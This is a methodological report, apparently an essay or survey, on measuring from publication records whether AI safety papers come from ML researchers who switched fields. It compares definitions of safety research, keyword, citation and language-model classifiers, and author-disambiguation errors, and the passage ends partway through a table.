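# Measuring from publication records how machine learning researchers move into AI safety

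## The question and the data used to answer it

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing goals their makers never intended. Alignment research aims to make a model behave as people want; a typical project uses human ratings of a language model's answers to train it to follow instructions. Interpretability research examines how a model works internally. One well-known method tests whether an image classifier has an internal signal for "striped" and how strongly that signal influences it to answer "zebra". Safety evaluation measures what a model can or will do, for instance by counting how often a chatbot explains how to make a poison when a tester disguises the request. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, sorted 2,182 safety papers from ten leading conferences by subject and found that 72% were on interpretability,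 alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weak points).

Such papers were rare in 2020 and are far more common now. Who writes them, and what did those researchers work on before?

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, offers a way to find out. It uses the information on a paper's first page (title, authors, institutions, date, abstract) and in its reference list. With this, a researcher can count papers by subject and year, link coauthors, or link papers that cite one another. A researcher can also sort one person's papers by date to see which subject came first. This matters most here, because only an author's earlier papers show which field they came from.

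### Where new safety authors could come from

The number of safety papers could double for several reasons. The new papers may come from converts, who are established machine learning (ML) researchers who changed topic, such as someone with ten papers on image recognition who starts to publish on interpretability. They may also come from field-trained researchers, whose first research papers were already about safety, or from people who arrive from outside ML, such as a neuroscientist who applies methods for reading brain recordings to artificial networks. The count can also grow through relabelling, without anyone moving into the field. A group that has studied for years how image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures may begin to write "safety" in its abstracts, or the person compiling the count may count a wider range of papers as safety.

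Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) gives some reason to take relabelling seriously. They searched two large indexes for AI papers that used forms of the words "safe", "robust" or "align", added others by following citations from influential work, and kept 383 after reading them. The largest group of these papers dealt with noise and outliers in data, a concern of statisticians long before anyone spoke of AI safety. If they are right that safety research extends older engineering practice, then an author who has published on noisy data for a decade has arguably been doing safety work that whole time.

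Each explanation implies a different past for the authors, and publication records preserve much of that past, so they can help decide between the explanations. The answer also has some practical importance, because converts can start at once and bring their skills with them, students need supervisors and several years of training, and relabelling adds no safety work.

Research on computer science as a whole suggests that the number of papers has grown mostly because more people are publishing. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) divided each paper equally among its authors, so that the number of papers in a year (P) equals the number of publishing authors (A) times their average output (Q), or P = A × Q. In logarithms, the growth of P is therefore the growth of A plus the growth of Q. For papers in AI-related categories on the preprint server arXiv, growth in the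 number of authors accounted for 102.7% of the growth in papers between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. The share exceeds 100% because average output fell slightly, so the number of authors grew a little faster than the number of papers. AI safety may differ from the wider AI literature, but if it follows the same pattern, its growth also comes mainly from authors new to the field. These authors need not be new to research, since Li and colleagues found that most people who posted their first computer science paper on arXiv had published before.

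### What the records contain

The basic data form a table with one row for each author of each paper. The rows below are invented.

| Author | Paper | Date | Topic | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hart | Faster training for image classifiers | 2018 | computer vision | University A |
| Hart | Finding features inside a language model | 2024 | interpretability | Company B |
| Menon | Finding features inside a language model | 2024 | interpretability | University A |
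| Duarte | Decoding speech from brain recordings | 2017 | neuroscience | Hospital C |
| Duarte | Probing a chatbot for deception | 2025 | safety evaluation | University D |
| Weller | Image classifiers and corrupted inputs | 2019 | robustness | University E |
| Weller | Safe image classifiers for corrupted inputs | 2025 | robustness, or safety? | University E |

Hart appears to have switched to AI safety, and Menon appears to have trained in it. Duarte came from neuroscience, and Weller seems to have worked on the same thing throughout. But without the 2018 row, Hart would be indistinguishable from Menon, so a missing early paper distorts this kind of study more than a missing late one.

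Five public sources supply most of the material, but none fills every column well. arXiv, where many ML authors post papers before or instead of formal publication, gives the title, the abstract, the authors' names as text, and subject categories such as cs.LG for machine learning. It also gives the date of the first version, which is often the earliest public record of the work. It lists affiliations only if the authors supplied them. The categories help little with the topic column, because a paper on aligning language models and a paper on training them faster can both be in cs.LG.

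The computer science bibliography dblp is a good source for identifying authors. According to dblp, its editors check new records largely by hand, completing abbreviated names and separating people who share a name. It is less useful for identifying topics, because it carries no abstracts, for copyright reasons, and does not always include keywords. Affiliations are also sometimes missing (Schenkel, 2018). dblp describes its own holdings as "still pretty incomplete".

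Two much larger databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, use software to do what the dblp editors do by hand. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) reports that Semantic Scholar, which the Allen Institute for AI runs, held about 205 million papers and 80 million authors in January 2023. It assigns each author an identifier and, where it can, each paper a field of study, but the fields are as broad as "computer science" and 60 million papers had none. Its embeddings are more useful for tracing topics. These are lists of numbers that a model computes from a paper's title and abstract so that related papers get similar numbers. Researchers can use them to measure how far an author's recent work is from their earlier work without first naming the subject of either.

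OpenAlex collects records from publishers' registration agencies, repositories and arXiv. Its software groups author names into individual people, matches affiliations to a register of institutions, and tags each work with topics, according to OpenAlex's *How it's built*. The topics are more specific than Semantic Scholar's fields. The affiliations need more caution, because *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) reports that OpenAlex has good coverage but less precise affiliation data than Scopus, a commercial index. That comparison covered leading journals, but ML researchers publish mainly at conferences, so the error for them could be larger or smaller.

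OpenReview, the website several ML conferences use to handle submissions and reviews, has two kinds of data that the other sources mostly lack, rejected papers (for at least some conferences) and authors' career histories. Anyone with a profile must enter at least one position with a start date and an institution, according to *Entering Institutional Data*, a page of OpenReview's user guide. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, asks its authors for all previous and current positions. A complete profile can therefore show when someone began a doctorate, while a list of papers gives only a rough indication. However, authors enter these histories themselves, and a profile that lists only a current job meets OpenReview's requirement.

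Researchers usually combine sources to cover the gaps. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, took lists of ML, ethics and security papers from dblp and then looked up the abstracts in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and OpenReview, finding them for 97.7% of 49,725 papers. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, merged six sources into a collection of 141,710 papers by 320,775 authors in natural language processing (NLP), ML and AI. Merging sources risks counting the same work twice. When a preprint later appears in conference proceedings, dblp keeps both entries, so an author with one safety project can seem to have two safety papers. Roytburg and Miller left out arXiv partly for this reason, but this also excluded work that never went through a conference.

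Some safety research appears in none of these sources. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point to LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two online forums where parts of the safety community publish and argue. If someone wrote there for three years before their first conference paper, publication records alone would show no earlier work in safety.

### Four decisions

Even perfect publication records would not directly show the share of converts to AI safety. Estimating it requires deciding which papers are about safety, which records belong to the same person, what change of topic counts as a switch, and how to divide credit for a paper among its authors.

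Which papers count as safety papers depends on the definition of safety and on the classifier, the procedure that assigns papers to topics. A classifier can be anything from a list of keywords to a language model that reads abstracts. Silva defines safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and puts robustness and explanation for narrower models in a separate class. Roytburg and Miller include robustness and explainability. Under the wider definition, Weller, in the invented table, wrote a safety paper in 2019 and has no earlier publications in another field to move from. Changing the definition can therefore change whether an author counts as having moved into safety, as well as the number of safety papers.

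Mistakes about authors' identities push the estimate in either direction. If a database splits Hart into two people, the second has only a safety paper and looks like a newcomer to research. If it merges Menon, a student, with an older namesake who worked on databases, Menon looks like someone who switched to safety from another field.

A single safety paper among twenty on other subjects is weak evidence that its author has moved into AI safety. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, label each computer scientist each year with the subfield of most of their papers that year, and record a move when the label changes from one active year to the next. An author who writes three vision papers and one safety paper in a year would stay in vision under such a rule. Jurgens instead compares how an author's papers divide among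 groups of conferences in 2015–2020 and 2021–2026. This comparison detects a gradual shift but cannot date it to a particular year.

How credit is divided matters because ML papers usually have several authors with different histories. The share of Hart and Menon's joint paper that goes to converts depends on the rule. Converts get 100% if any paper with a convert among its authors counts as their work, 50% if each of n authors receives 1/n, and 0% if the first author gets all the credit and Menon is listed first. Under equal shares and first-author credit, the shares add up to the number of papers, whereas giving every author a full paper inflates the total as teams grow. Neither of these two rules measures who did the work. Jurgens runs one version of the analysis only on papers where the researcher is first or last author, because these authors probably had more say in where a paper went.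 A study of safety could do the same to look for those who chose the topic.

### What researchers have measured so far

The quantitative literature on AI safety began by studying papers rather than researchers. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, wrote keyword queries for eleven areas, including AI ethics and reward hacking (a system that scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted). They adjusted the queries in Scopus until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant, then ran them in Web of Science and Google Scholar as well. Looking at work from 1985 to 2019, they found a marked rise after 2015, with interpretability and explanation contributing most. They also ranked journals and techniques by frequency. They did not examine who wrote the papers or what those researchers had written before, which was a reasonable limit for a first survey of a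 young field.

Later studies use better classifiers to answer the same sort of question. Silva had a language model read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, which is a great improvement on keyword matching. The result is still a count of papers per year, which could reflect any mixture of researchers who switched to safety, new students and relabelled work.

Studies of co-authorship come closer to tracking individual researchers. Roytburg and Miller built a network linking authors who have written together, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. The network reveals little about which fields researchers came from, because Roytburg and Miller first removed every paper that concerned neither subject. An author they class as purely safety may have written twenty computer vision papers that the filter discarded. The data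 also omit work from before 2020.

Studies of migration between fields follow individual researchers over time, but in other fields or at a coarser scale. Lu and colleagues tracked 3.7 million computer scientists and found that 53.81% of 918,862 changes of subfield were moves into AI. They treat AI as a single subfield, so a move from image recognition to alignment would not count as a change. Jurgens followed 4,181 established NLP authors, whose papers have shifted towards general ML conferences. Authors can change venue without changing subject, and Jurgens tests the two explanations against each other. Both studies show that public records can be used to trace careers on a large scale. No published study appears to have traced ML authors into AI safety and reported what share of safety papers comes from those who moved.

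## What counts as a safety paper

Two studies can count different numbers of safety papers because they define safety differently, or because their classifiers apply the definition differently.

Four invented papers help compare the options. The first describes an image classifier trained to recognise objects in blurred or corrupted photographs. The second presents a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer questions its developer trained it to refuse. The third uses a toy model, a network small enough to study in full, to investigate how neural networks store concepts. The fourth describes a system trained on human feedback, such as people's ratings of its outputs.

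### A narrow definition and a broad one

Silva's narrow definition follows the field's research agendas and the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish. It covers the dangers of misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Silva classifies work on narrower models as reliability. Work on discrimination, loss of privacy and similar harms to people is classified as ethics, and everything else as general ML.

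This definition is too short to settle how many papers should be classified, so Silva adds rules for borderline cases. Work on attacking vision models counts as reliability, but work on attacking language models or AI agents counts as safety. Interpretability work counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if it studies a toy model. Work on explaining automated decisions to the people they affect counts as ethics.

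The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a broad definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research as work that tries to make AI systems, however powerful, do their intended job in real use with few harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness, explainability, alignment, monitoring and unwanted bias, but not most privacy research or general improvements in accuracy. Roytburg and Miller also use a broad definition but assign bias to ethics. Work on robustness, uncertainty, verification and explanation counts as safety research under each of the broad definitions, whatever the ML model.

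| Invented paper | Narrow definition | Broad definition | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier and corrupted photographs | No (reliability) | Yes | The kind of model |
| Jailbreak of a chatbot | Yes | Yes | Both definitions cover it directly |
| Interpretability of a toy model | Yes | Yes | Silva's rule on general insight |
| Learning from human feedback | Yes for a chatbot, probably not for a robot arm | Usually yes | What the feedback is for |

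The toy-model paper meets the narrow definition only because of the extra rule, since a toy model is far from a highly capable system. The human-feedback paper is harder to classify, because Silva's alignment-training subfield clearly covers teaching a chatbot to follow instructions, but the same technique can teach a robot arm to fold towels. Even the image classifier's status under the broad definition is less certain than it seems, because ETO's staff were less likely to accept papers whose case rested on higher benchmark scores.

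### Keywords and citation clusters

The simplest way to classify papers is a word search. A program checks each title and abstract for a list of chosen terms and includes any paper with a match. Other researchers can easily check and repeat the search. But it can include unrelated papers, because words have several uses ("alignment" can mean fitting one medical image over another). It can also miss safety papers that use none of the listed terms. For example, it could miss "Toy Models of Superposition" if the abstract mentioned only neurons and features.

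Roytburg and Miller tested how well such a search works. They drew up 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, mainly from surveys of the two fields, and tried them on 225 papers: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 unrelated ones from the ML conference NeurIPS. The safety terms matched 68 of the 75 safety papers (90.67%), but also 41.3% of the papers that were not about safety. The first figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the 75 safety papers came from the same surveys as the terms.

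An error rate of 41.3% would make a count far too high, since most ML papers have nothing to do with safety. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 papers are safety papers. A search with these rates would keep 272 of them, along with about 4,000 of the other papers.

In practice the search was much stricter than that. Roytburg and Miller ran it on 102,329 conference papers, and only 11,831 (11.6%) matched a term on either list. If the safety terms alone matched 41.3% of ordinary papers, the total would have been several times higher. Perhaps the 41.3% includes the ethics papers in the test, many of which use words such as "transparency" that also occur in safety research. Roytburg and Miller judged keywords too loose to use alone, so they gave the 11,831 papers to a language model, which kept 6,442. They then used the keywords again to label these papers: 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only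 ethics terms, and 609 both.

Citation clusters rely less on vocabulary. Papers on the same problem tend to cite one another, so software can group millions of papers by their references before anyone names a topic. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched CSET's map of such clusters for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns its goal from people instead of having it specified in advance.

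Toner and Acharya used keywords only to identify promising clusters. They found 42 in which at least 5% of the papers contained a search term and at least half were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each and cut the list to 13. Then they read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each remaining cluster and dropped any in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers, less than 1% of the AI research on the map.

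This procedure can find relevant papers that contain none of the search terms, but it also includes every irrelevant paper in a chosen cluster. In the largest cluster, on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), Toner and Acharya judged 96% of papers relevant. In a cluster on robots that learn from people, they judged 68% relevant. Multiplying each cluster's size by its share of relevant papers gives roughly 12,700 relevant papers and 2,500 irrelevant ones. These shares are uncertain. For one reward-learning cluster, the main text gives 81% and the appendix gives 56%.

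The human-feedback paper could well fall into one of the reward-learning clusters. Toner and Acharya called reward learning a more awkward fit for "AI safety" than the other two areas, because much of the work aimed to make robots more responsive to individual users. Meanwhile, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which turned worries about advanced AI into a list of technical problems and belongs in any history of the field, fell outside the eight clusters. It was in another cluster, with popular books on superintelligence and the singularity.

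Clusters also change as new papers add new citations. CSET updated its map in August 2021, and by the time Toner and Acharya published, none of their eight clusters existed in its original form, although each had a close successor. This is a serious drawback for a study of careers, because an author's old papers could move from one field to another without the author doing anything.

### A classifier trained on examples

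A trained classifier learns from papers that people have already labelled. According to ETO's *Documentation*, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as safety or not under the broad definition. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of these, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. Many of the articles came from places where safety research was likely to appear, so they probably included more borderline cases than AI research as a whole. Still, these were trained readers with a written definition, and a classifier that learns from their labels can hardly be more reliable than they were.

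ETO then wrote 83 rules of thumb, most of them searches for particular words, phrases or publication dates. Each rule indicates whether an article is about safety, software combines these results into provisional labels, and a statistical model learns from the labels. This approach, known as weak supervision, makes up for unreliable labels by producing many of them with little effort.

The finished model had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% against the human labels. So about 27 of every 100 articles it flagged were not safety papers under ETO's definition, and it missed about 20 of every 100 real safety papers.

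In a total, these errors partly cancel. Let F be the number of flagged articles and T the true number of safety papers. The number of correctly flagged articles equals both F × precision and T × recall, so

T = F × 0.731 / 0.798 ≈ 0.92F.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, which this formula would reduce to about 41,000. The correction assumes that the test articles resemble the whole collection. If the test articles contained a higher proportion of safety papers, as seems likely, the true precision and the true count are both lower. Wrongly included papers and missed papers can also offset each other in a total, but each one still makes an individual researcher's publication list less accurate.

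The classifier also uses publication dates as a clue. If a recent date makes the safety label more likely, some of the measured growth comes from the classifier itself. ETO reports that safety research grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, but puts it at only about 2% of AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, also gives 2%. Under this broad definition, safety research therefore seems to have grown at about the same pace as the rest of AI.

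### Asking a language model

The most recent studies use a language model to classify papers. The researcher writes the definition into a prompt, adds a paper's title and abstract, and asks for a label, often with a reason. This method doesn't need thousands of hand-labelled examples, and a new definition requires only a new prompt. However, the results depend on how authors present their work, because two teams can run similar experiments and write very different abstracts.

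Roytburg and Miller used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash for their second filter. They asked it whether a paper's main contribution was to safety or ethics, and told it to reject papers with only a loose connection to either. Two people then checked 120 of its decisions. They agreed with each other on 111 papers, and one agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113. All 120 papers had already passed the keyword search, so this test doesn't measure how many safety papers the keywords had discarded.

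Roytburg and Miller report the agreement between the two people as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>),

where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of matching labels and p<sub>e</sub> the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. But 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925, so their figure looks like plain agreement under the wrong name, and the true kappa would be lower.

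Silva used a DeepSeek model instead of keywords to sort all 69,290 papers into the four classes, with instructions to choose safety or ethics when in doubt. The model classed 3,172 papers as safety. Silva then used a second prompt, about 4,100 words long with many worked borderline cases, to classify safety as a side note, one of two equal goals, or the main goal of each of these papers. Removing the papers where safety was a side note left 2,182 confirmed safety papers. These included 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%.

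To test the labels, Silva had a second model, Gemma 4 26B, repeat the work on samples of 400 and 454 papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage (κ = 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.94) and 95% of the time on the choice among all four classes (κ = 0.85). They agreed less often on how central the topic was, matching on 85% of papers with a kappa of only 0.46 (interval 0.30 to 0.61). Most papers pass this test, so the models would often agree by chance, about 72% of the time by the reported figures. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such lopsided labels, gives 0.79.

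A human, one of the paper's authors, then judged the cases where the models disagreed. On centrality, this person sided with the main model in 29 of 34 cases. On the first-stage screen, they sided with it in only 12 of 30. In the other 18, the main model had kept a paper that the human would have dropped, as one would expect from a screen designed to keep doubtful papers. A more important limitation is that both models used the same prompt. Their agreement shows that the instructions are clear enough to follow, but no human looked for papers that both had misjudged.

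The centrality test greatly changes how fast the field appears to grow. Silva reports that the share of papers passing the first-stage screen was 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the confirmed share every year, and takes this as evidence that the trend is real. Both shares do rise, but a constant gap has a much larger proportional effect when the shares are small. On those figures, the screened share rose fourfold, from about 2% to about 8%, while the confirmed share rose thirteenfold. Most of the difference comes from the label on which the two models agreed least.

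A conference tracker posted on LessWrong in 2026, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers three leading ML conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) over a longer period. Another DeepSeek model labelled 2,328 of 55,794 accepted papers (4.2%) as safety, based on their titles and abstracts. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. This 25-fold increase starts from only nine papers, and it would have been 16-fold if the model had labelled five more as safety in 2019. The post gives no agreement statistics, but it publishes the model's reasoning for every safety paper so that readers can look for mistakes.

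In the years that both studies cover, their results are very close.

| Year | Silva, ten conferences | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, three conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 of 6,946 (0.5%) | 26 of 3,669 (0.7%) |
| 2023 | 160 of 10,736 (1.5%) | 101 of 6,619 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 580 of 14,513 (4.0%) | 370 of 8,905 (4.2%) |
| 2025 | 1,282 of 20,160 (6.4%) | 744 of 12,249 (6.1%) |

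The two studies are probably not independent, so their agreement is not strong confirmation. Both have a safety class subtitled "frontier & misalignment" and another class that groups truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI. All 17 of the tracker's safety subfields are among Silva's 19. Both studies use models from the same family, and Silva's ten conferences include the tracker's three. Silva credits the subfields to published research agendas and does not cite the tracker, and neither work mentions a common rubric. Still, two teams working separately would be unlikely to choose such similar categories. The agreement is better evidence that this way of sorting papers gives stable results than that it sorts them correctly.

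### The same papers in two classifications

Silva also compared results with Roytburg and Miller's, paper by paper. Roytburg and Miller had classified 5,446 papers from conferences that both studies covered, and Silva found 4,317 of them by matching titles within each conference and year. The rows below give Roytburg and Miller's labels, and the percentages show how Silva's first-stage screen classified the same papers.

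| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Safety | Reliability | General ML | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% | 9.6% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% | 18.3% |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% | 81.1% |

The two studies largely agree about ethics, but they disagree about safety on nearly three papers in four, even though Silva's screen was the lenient first stage. The second stage removed almost a third of the papers that the screen had labeled as safety.

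Silva attributes the disagreement to the definitions, and this clearly accounts for the 31.0% of papers that Silva classed as reliability, which would include the image-classifier paper. But even together, Silva's safety and reliability classes, combined to imitate the broad definition, cover only 58.3% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety. The difference over reliability therefore explains less than half of the disagreement.

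The largest group, 32.1%, is in general ML. According to Silva, these papers use the vocabulary of safety in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, where a system that learns by reward avoids actions it has little data about. If so, many of them may be false positives that passed both of Roytburg and Miller's filters. They could also be real safety papers that Silva's model failed to recognise, or papers that fit Roytburg and Miller's wording ("robust, reliable, and behave as intended") but fall outside Silva's narrower reliability class. People would have to read a sample of the papers to tell which explanation applies, and neither study reports such a check. The remaining 9.6% are in ethics and probably include work on social bias in language models, which Silva's rules normally classify as ethics.

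The comparison is also one-sided because it starts from the papers Roytburg and Miller selected, so the two collections of safety papers overlap even less than the 27.3% figure suggests. The percentages in the safety column correspond to about 680 papers, while Silva's screen found 3,172 safety papers in all. Some of the rest are missing because Roytburg and Miller had no data for ICML or NeurIPS in 2025, when safety papers were most numerous. Others must have failed the keyword search or the filter that followed it, or had titles that did not match.

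The results of Silva's screen vary greatly by conference. It placed 96.6% of Roytburg and Miller's papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, in either ethics or safety, but only 37.3% of those from NeurIPS. ML researchers who move into safety are likely to publish at conferences such as NeurIPS, so the labels are least reliable for the authors who matter most to this report.

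### The case for each definition

The best argument for the narrow definition is that it covers a distinct set of problems. Leading developers have written frameworks that call for action when a model could help build a weapon or escape control, and Silva chose the definition to match them. Better performance on blurred photographs does little to reduce either danger. If every gain in reliability counted as safety research, much ordinary engineering would qualify, and a rise in the number of safety papers would no longer show that more people were working on misuse or misalignment.

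The weakness of this definition is that whether a paper counts depends on the kind of model it studies, and therefore on when it was published. A researcher who published attacks on image classifiers in 2018 and on language models in 2024, perhaps using much the same mathematics, is credited with a safety paper only for the 2024 work. As language models spread through ML, more papers meet the definition even if researchers' methods and aims stay the same.

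A broad definition depends less on the date, since it applies the same test to an image classifier from 2015 and a chatbot from 2026. Its supporters can also point out that ordinary systems do serious harm. A car that fails to recognise a pedestrian in the rain may kill someone, even if its software could never escape human control. Older ML safety agendas included robustness for such reasons. ETO's aim is more practical. It tries to cover many plausible meanings of the term, and warns that its figures may cover a different body of research from the one a reader with a specific meaning has in mind.

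In a study of careers, the broad definition has the disadvantage of hiding a researcher's move from robustness to jailbreaks. The narrow definition shows the move but may exaggerate it. It is therefore better to give reliability a separate label, as Silva does, than to classify each paper only as safety or not. The researcher's record would then show a move from reliability to safety, and readers could decide whether to call that a change of field.

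## Whose record it is and where the record begins

To find out what a safety paper's author did before writing it, a study must sort papers by topic, work out which earlier papers are by the same person, and look back far enough to find them.

### Joining papers into one person

The best evidence that two papers are by the same person is a shared identifier. Researchers can register for an ORCID, a number that stays with them when they change their name or employer, and include it when they submit a paper. Many papers carry no ORCID, so databases also rely on indirect evidence. OpenAlex's *Disambiguation* lists six signals that its software weighs: similar names, shared coauthors, the same institutions, related topics, overlapping citations and, where available, an ORCID. If "A. Ruiz" and "Ana Ruiz" have both written with the same two colleagues at the same university, they are probably one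 person. An ORCID is the strongest signal, but according to OpenAlex the software relies most on names, because every paper has them. It can even merge two records that have different ORCIDs.

As the cases of Hart and Menon showed, a database can split one person or merge several. The invented records below contain both mistakes.

| Paper | Year | Topic | Real author | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
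| Outlining organs in medical scans | 2014 | computer vision | Ana Ruiz | 1 |
| Faster object detection | 2018 | computer vision | Ana Ruiz | 1 |
| Finding features inside a language model | 2024 | interpretability | Ana Ruiz | 2 |
| Predicting which films viewers will like | 2012 | recommender systems | Andrés Ruiz | 3 |
| Recommendations from sparse data | 2016 | recommender systems | Andrés Ruiz | 3 |
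| Testing AI agents for sabotage | 2025 | safety evaluation | Alba Ruiz | 3 |

Ana Ruiz is a convert, and Alba Ruiz is a doctoral student who trained in the field. The identifiers suggest the opposite, because Ana's safety paper is the only one under identifier 2, while Alba's follows two papers by Andrés under identifier 3. The calculated share of converts, one in two, is still correct, although both authors are in the wrong group.

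In general the errors will not cancel so neatly. Let c be the true share of converts among safety authors, s the share of converts whose safety papers have become separated from their earlier work, and g the share of other authors whom the database has merged with an older ML researcher. The measured share of converts is then

m = c(1 − s) + (1 − c)g.

Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, gives a rough idea of s. Porter compared OpenAlex and a rival database, Dimensions, with publication records that 30 research institutions keep for their own staff. OpenAlex gave 35.1% of the matched researchers more than one identifier. Porter also took researchers with reliable records in Dimensions and looked up 189,718 of their newly added works in OpenAlex. OpenAlex credited 79% of these works to the same researcher and put 66% of the rest under identifiers it had recently created, so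 about 14% of the new works appeared to be by a new person. If s is 14%, and we assume for illustration that c is 60% and g is 5%, the measured share is 54%.

The rate of splitting, s, may well be higher for converts. Someone who leaves a university vision group for a company's safety team changes institution, coauthors, topic and probably reading list, which removes four of OpenAlex's six signals. The software may therefore be most likely to split the records of the people such a study is looking for. If changing topic doubled s to 28%, the measured share in the same example would fall to 45%.

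The comparison could favour Dimensions, because Porter works for Digital Science, which makes Dimensions, and because the institutions' records may draw on Dimensions but apparently not on OpenAlex. The test also covered journal articles from all fields rather than ML conference papers. But other researchers have found the same problem. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, found the papers of the Nobel laureate Claudia Goldin under three profiles. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport research, found one author's work under five.

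Merging is harder to measure. Porter found 137,947 OpenAlex identifiers with more than 40 institutions each, compared with 4,166 in Dimensions, and argues that no single career could include so many employers. However, *OpenAlex* (2025) found that the database sometimes lists a paper's funders, or even unrelated companies, as its authors' employers, so some of those identifiers may each belong to one person whose employers are badly misrecorded. The OpenAlex record for "Xiaohong Chen", which *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found to have 19,030 publications, is more clearly a merger. That study reports that such errors are especially common with Chinese names but predicts that they will have little effect on its measure of how often authors change topic. A few merged records could have a larger effect in a small field such as safety.

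Simple rules for repairing records can also create errors. *Beyond coauthorship* starts from OpenAlex's identifiers, combines those that share an ORCID, and matches surname and first initial when nothing else is available. The last step would merge Ana, Andrés and Alba Ruiz into one person. Such errors matter little for a map of who works with whom, and the study estimates that the split records it found could add at most 0.15% to the links. They matter more when one misattributed paper can change whether someone counts as a convert.

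Li and colleagues linked the records more carefully. They standardised the names on arXiv's computer science papers for differences such as accents and punctuation, then looked for each new author's profiles in OpenAlex. They accepted a match if the records shared an identifier or other direct evidence. This linked 95.1% of the 647,354 authors who entered between 2010 and 2024, and a statistical model that compares publication histories linked another 2.7%. On 1,190 authors held back for testing, the full procedure ranked possible matches more accurately than two existing tools. They also found that 16.6% of the entrants had work under more than one OpenAlex profile, so a study that used OpenAlex's identifiers unchanged would have had an incomplete history for about one author in six.

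A study of moves into safety could add two simple checks. The first, which Porter uses, is to look for papers on which two of a researcher's supposed identifiers both appear, because nobody can be their own coauthor. The second is to repeat the analysis using only authors with an ORCID. Zhou and Sun (2024), in *Evaluating authorship disambiguation quality through anomaly analysis on researchers' career transition*, treated improbable career moves as a sign of mistaken identity and found significantly fewer of them among ORCID holders. If the share of converts changed sharply in that group, errors in the identifiers could be one reason, though ORCID holders may also have different careers from other researchers.

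### Histories that start too late

Even when every author is correctly identified, the data may start after an author began publishing. Silva's collection of conference papers starts in 2020, so someone who had published on image recognition since 2012, had no paper in 2020 and wrote a first safety paper in 2021 would look like a newcomer.

This error shrinks as the years pass, which can create a trend where there is none. Suppose that half of each year's new safety authors have an ML record, and that each of them had a 50% chance of publishing in any earlier year. If the data start in 2020 and an author's first safety paper appears k years later, the measured share of authors with an earlier record is

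0.5 × (1 − 0.5<sup>k</sup>).

This gives 0% in 2020, 25% in 2021, 37.5% in 2022 and 48% in 2025. A researcher who trusted these figures would report a rising share of converts, when the true share was 50% every year. Researchers can avoid this error by searching the same number of years for each person's earlier work, say the ten before their first safety paper, even if the count of safety papers begins in 2020.

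Relying on one outlet has a similar effect, because people start using it at different points in their careers. Li and colleagues found that the number of computer science papers on arXiv grew 12.3-fold between 2010 and 2023, while formal publications in dblp only doubled. Part of the difference came from established researchers starting to post preprints. Among people whose first arXiv paper was a computer science paper from 2024, and who could be checked against dblp, 43.8% already had formal publications in the subject.

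The most recent years pose a different problem because databases take time to index new work. Li and colleagues could not link 11.1% of the authors who entered in 2025, compared with 2.2% of those who entered from 2010 to 2024. A study that treated unlinked authors as beginners would find a sudden increase in beginners in its final year.

### How many new names to expect

Li and colleagues also show how quickly the authors of a growing field change. They divided the people with a computer science paper on arXiv in 2025 into three groups:

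| Authors active in 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First arXiv computer science paper after 2021 | 203,928 | 66% |
| Entered before 2021, no paper in 2021, active again in 2025 | 36,574 | 12% |
| Also active in 2021 | 68,081 | 22% |

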